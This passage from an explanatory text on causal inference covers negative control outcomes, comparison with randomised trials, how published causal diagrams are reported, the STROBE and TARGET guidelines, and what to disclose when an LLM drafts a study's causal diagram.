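A negative control outcome is one that the treatment cannot affect but that has the same confounders as the real outcome. If the treatment appears to affect it, some confounding probably remains in the analysis. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (TARGET), a 2025 guideline by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, lists such controls among the checks that authors may report.

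In the drug example, suppose that severity also worsens a hearing score by 0.4 per unit, and that the drug has no effect on hearing. If the analyst fails to adjust for severity, each unit of dose will appear to worsen hearing by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The main estimate is biased by the same amount, at −0.2 instead of −0.4. The two biases match because severity affects both outcomes equally, which an analyst could not assume in a real study.

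The same test would miss the other two critical errors. If the analyst adjusts for severity and later blood pressure, or for severity and hospital admissions, the apparent effect on hearing is zero, but the estimates for the main outcome are still wrong, at −0.1 and +0.3 respectively. A negative control that shows no effect is therefore weak evidence that the whole adjustment set is right.

Choosing a negative control outcome also requires the causal assumption that the treatment does not affect it. Broken bones would be a poor choice if the drug makes some patients faint and fall. An LLM can suggest candidates, but experts should confirm the assumption for each one.

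The treatment can also serve as the negative control, as the placebo capsules did in the Coronary Drug Project.

### Comparison with a randomised trial

A randomised trial can help settle a disputed edge. If a trial of the drug found an effect of −0.4, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to −0.3, the graph that gives an estimate of −0.1 would be hard to defend.

This comparison is fair only if the trial and the observational study estimate the same effect. A trial might use higher doses, follow patients for less time or exclude older people, and any of these could change the effect. If only some of the study's patients would have qualified for the trial, the analyst can first compare the trial's result with the study's result for those patients. Agreement in that group is encouraging, but it can sometimes occur because two errors cancel out, and it doesn't guarantee a correct result for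 the other patients.

When no trial exists, the analyst can describe a trial that would answer the question and imitate it as closely as the data allow. Researchers call this target trial emulation. It requires a clear starting date for each patient. Nothing that happens after that date counts as a baseline variable, so an analyst using this method would not treat later hospital admissions as a confounder.

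Such mistakes are common even without LLMs. According to Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, 70% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022 had at least one bias caused by the study's design.

### How researchers report their diagrams

Readers can judge an analysis only if they can see its assumptions, but Tennant and colleagues found that many articles left out the most basic ones. Of the 234 articles they reviewed, 144 (62%) made a diagram available, 115 (49%) stated the adjustment set that it implied and 48 (21%) stated which causal effect was being estimated.

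Researchers who draw a causal diagram may not use the adjustment set it implies. In 159 of the 234 articles, the main results included estimates based on a different set or one of unclear origin. The articles date from 2017 or earlier, but Deng and Du's review of leading journals found similar mismatches.

Published diagrams can also be hard to read. On their first attempt, Tennant and colleagues miscounted the variables or arrows in 56 of the 144 diagrams. After accounting for size and layout, they made errors in 32% of the diagrams drawn with DAGitty and 50% of the others. Sharing the diagram as a file that software can open would avoid this problem and let readers test other versions.

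Tennant and colleagues recommend that authors:

- state the effect they want to estimate and share the diagram
- include important variables that nobody measured
- arrange the diagram so that all arrows run in the same direction
- assume an arrow between any two variables unless they can justify leaving it out
- state the adjustment set and report the estimate it gives, without changes
- justify any other adjustment set and report its results separately

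The advice about missing arrows applies especially to an LLM's draft, since the model may have omitted an arrow only because it was uncertain. The last two recommendations also suit a study in which several graphs remain, since each adjustment set gets its own estimate.

### Reporting guidelines

STROBE, published in 2007, is the general reporting guideline for observational studies in epidemiology. EQUATOR Network's record for *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement*, updated in June 2026, still lists the 2007 version and no extension for AI. TARGET appeared in September 2025 and covers only studies that explicitly emulate a randomised trial. The table, based on EQUATOR Network's *The STROBE reporting checklist* and the TARGET text by Cashin and colleagues, shows the items most relevant to causal assumptions.

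| Subject | STROBE | TARGET |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Define potential confounders (item 7). Say which ones the analysis adjusted for and why (16a). | Describe the assumptions about confounding and how the data represent the variables involved (7g). |
| Sensitivity analyses | Describe them (12e) and report them (17). | Describe them for each effect (7h) and report all results (14). |
| Limitations | Discuss the direction and size of any potential bias (19). | Discuss how plausible the assumptions are (16). |

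Neither checklist mentions causal diagrams or LLMs. The explanation of item 7g in TARGET adds that authors should justify their choice of baseline variables, which applies to a confounder whether it came from a person or a model. But authors could follow either guideline without disclosing that an LLM drafted the diagram.

TRIPOD-LLM, another guideline from 2025, does concern language models. According to the EQUATOR Network, it covers studies that develop, tune, evaluate or engineer prompts for an LLM. That clearly includes a paper that tests how well a model draws causal diagrams, but less clearly a drug study that uses an LLM only to draft its diagram. The guideline's emphasis on transparency and human oversight would still suit the drug study.

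Journals are starting to require the newer guidance. *Raising the bar for causal inference* (Lumbard, 2025) announced that new target trial emulations in *PLOS Medicine* should follow TARGET.

Researchers who plan to submit a study to the US Food and Drug Administration or the European Medicines Agency should check the agency's current guidance on AI and on real-world data (data from ordinary care), because a journal's checklist does not determine what a drug regulator will accept. Before starting the analysis, they should also ask the agency what evidence it would want for a diagram that an LLM drafted.

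### What to add when an LLM drafted the diagram

The existing guidelines cover much of the analysis, but readers also need to know how the LLM's proposals became the final graphs. Most of these details can go in a supplement.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, dates of use and settings | Models differ, and a company may change or withdraw one. |
| Full prompts, variable definitions and number of runs | Wording and chance can change the proposed edges. |
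| Every proposed edge, including those that reviewers rejected | Readers can see what the review changed and challenge a decision. |
| Reviewers' professions, local knowledge and first answers | Readers can judge who checked the edges and whether the model influenced them. |
| Files of all surviving graphs, with their adjustment sets | Other researchers can repeat or extend the analysis. |
| An estimate for each adjustment set | Readers can see which conclusions depend on a disputed edge. |

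Edges that experts rejected are easy to leave out of a paper because they don't affect the final estimate. But without them, readers can't tell whether experts corrected two edges or 20. If many studies published their rejected edges, researchers could also learn which mistakes a model tends to make.

The analyst should fix the set of graphs and register the analysis plan before estimating any effects. Otherwise, the analyst could easily try several models or prompts and keep the graph that gives the most attractive result. If reviewers change an edge later, the article should give the reason and both estimates.

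The main text should state how the remaining doubt changes the estimated effect. For the large version of the drug study, the result could read: "Each unit of dose lowered the outcome score by 0.4 if staff measured blood pressure after the first dose, and by 0.1 if they measured it before." The text should also state that the records lacked the date of the reading, so that a researcher who can find the date knows which estimate to use.
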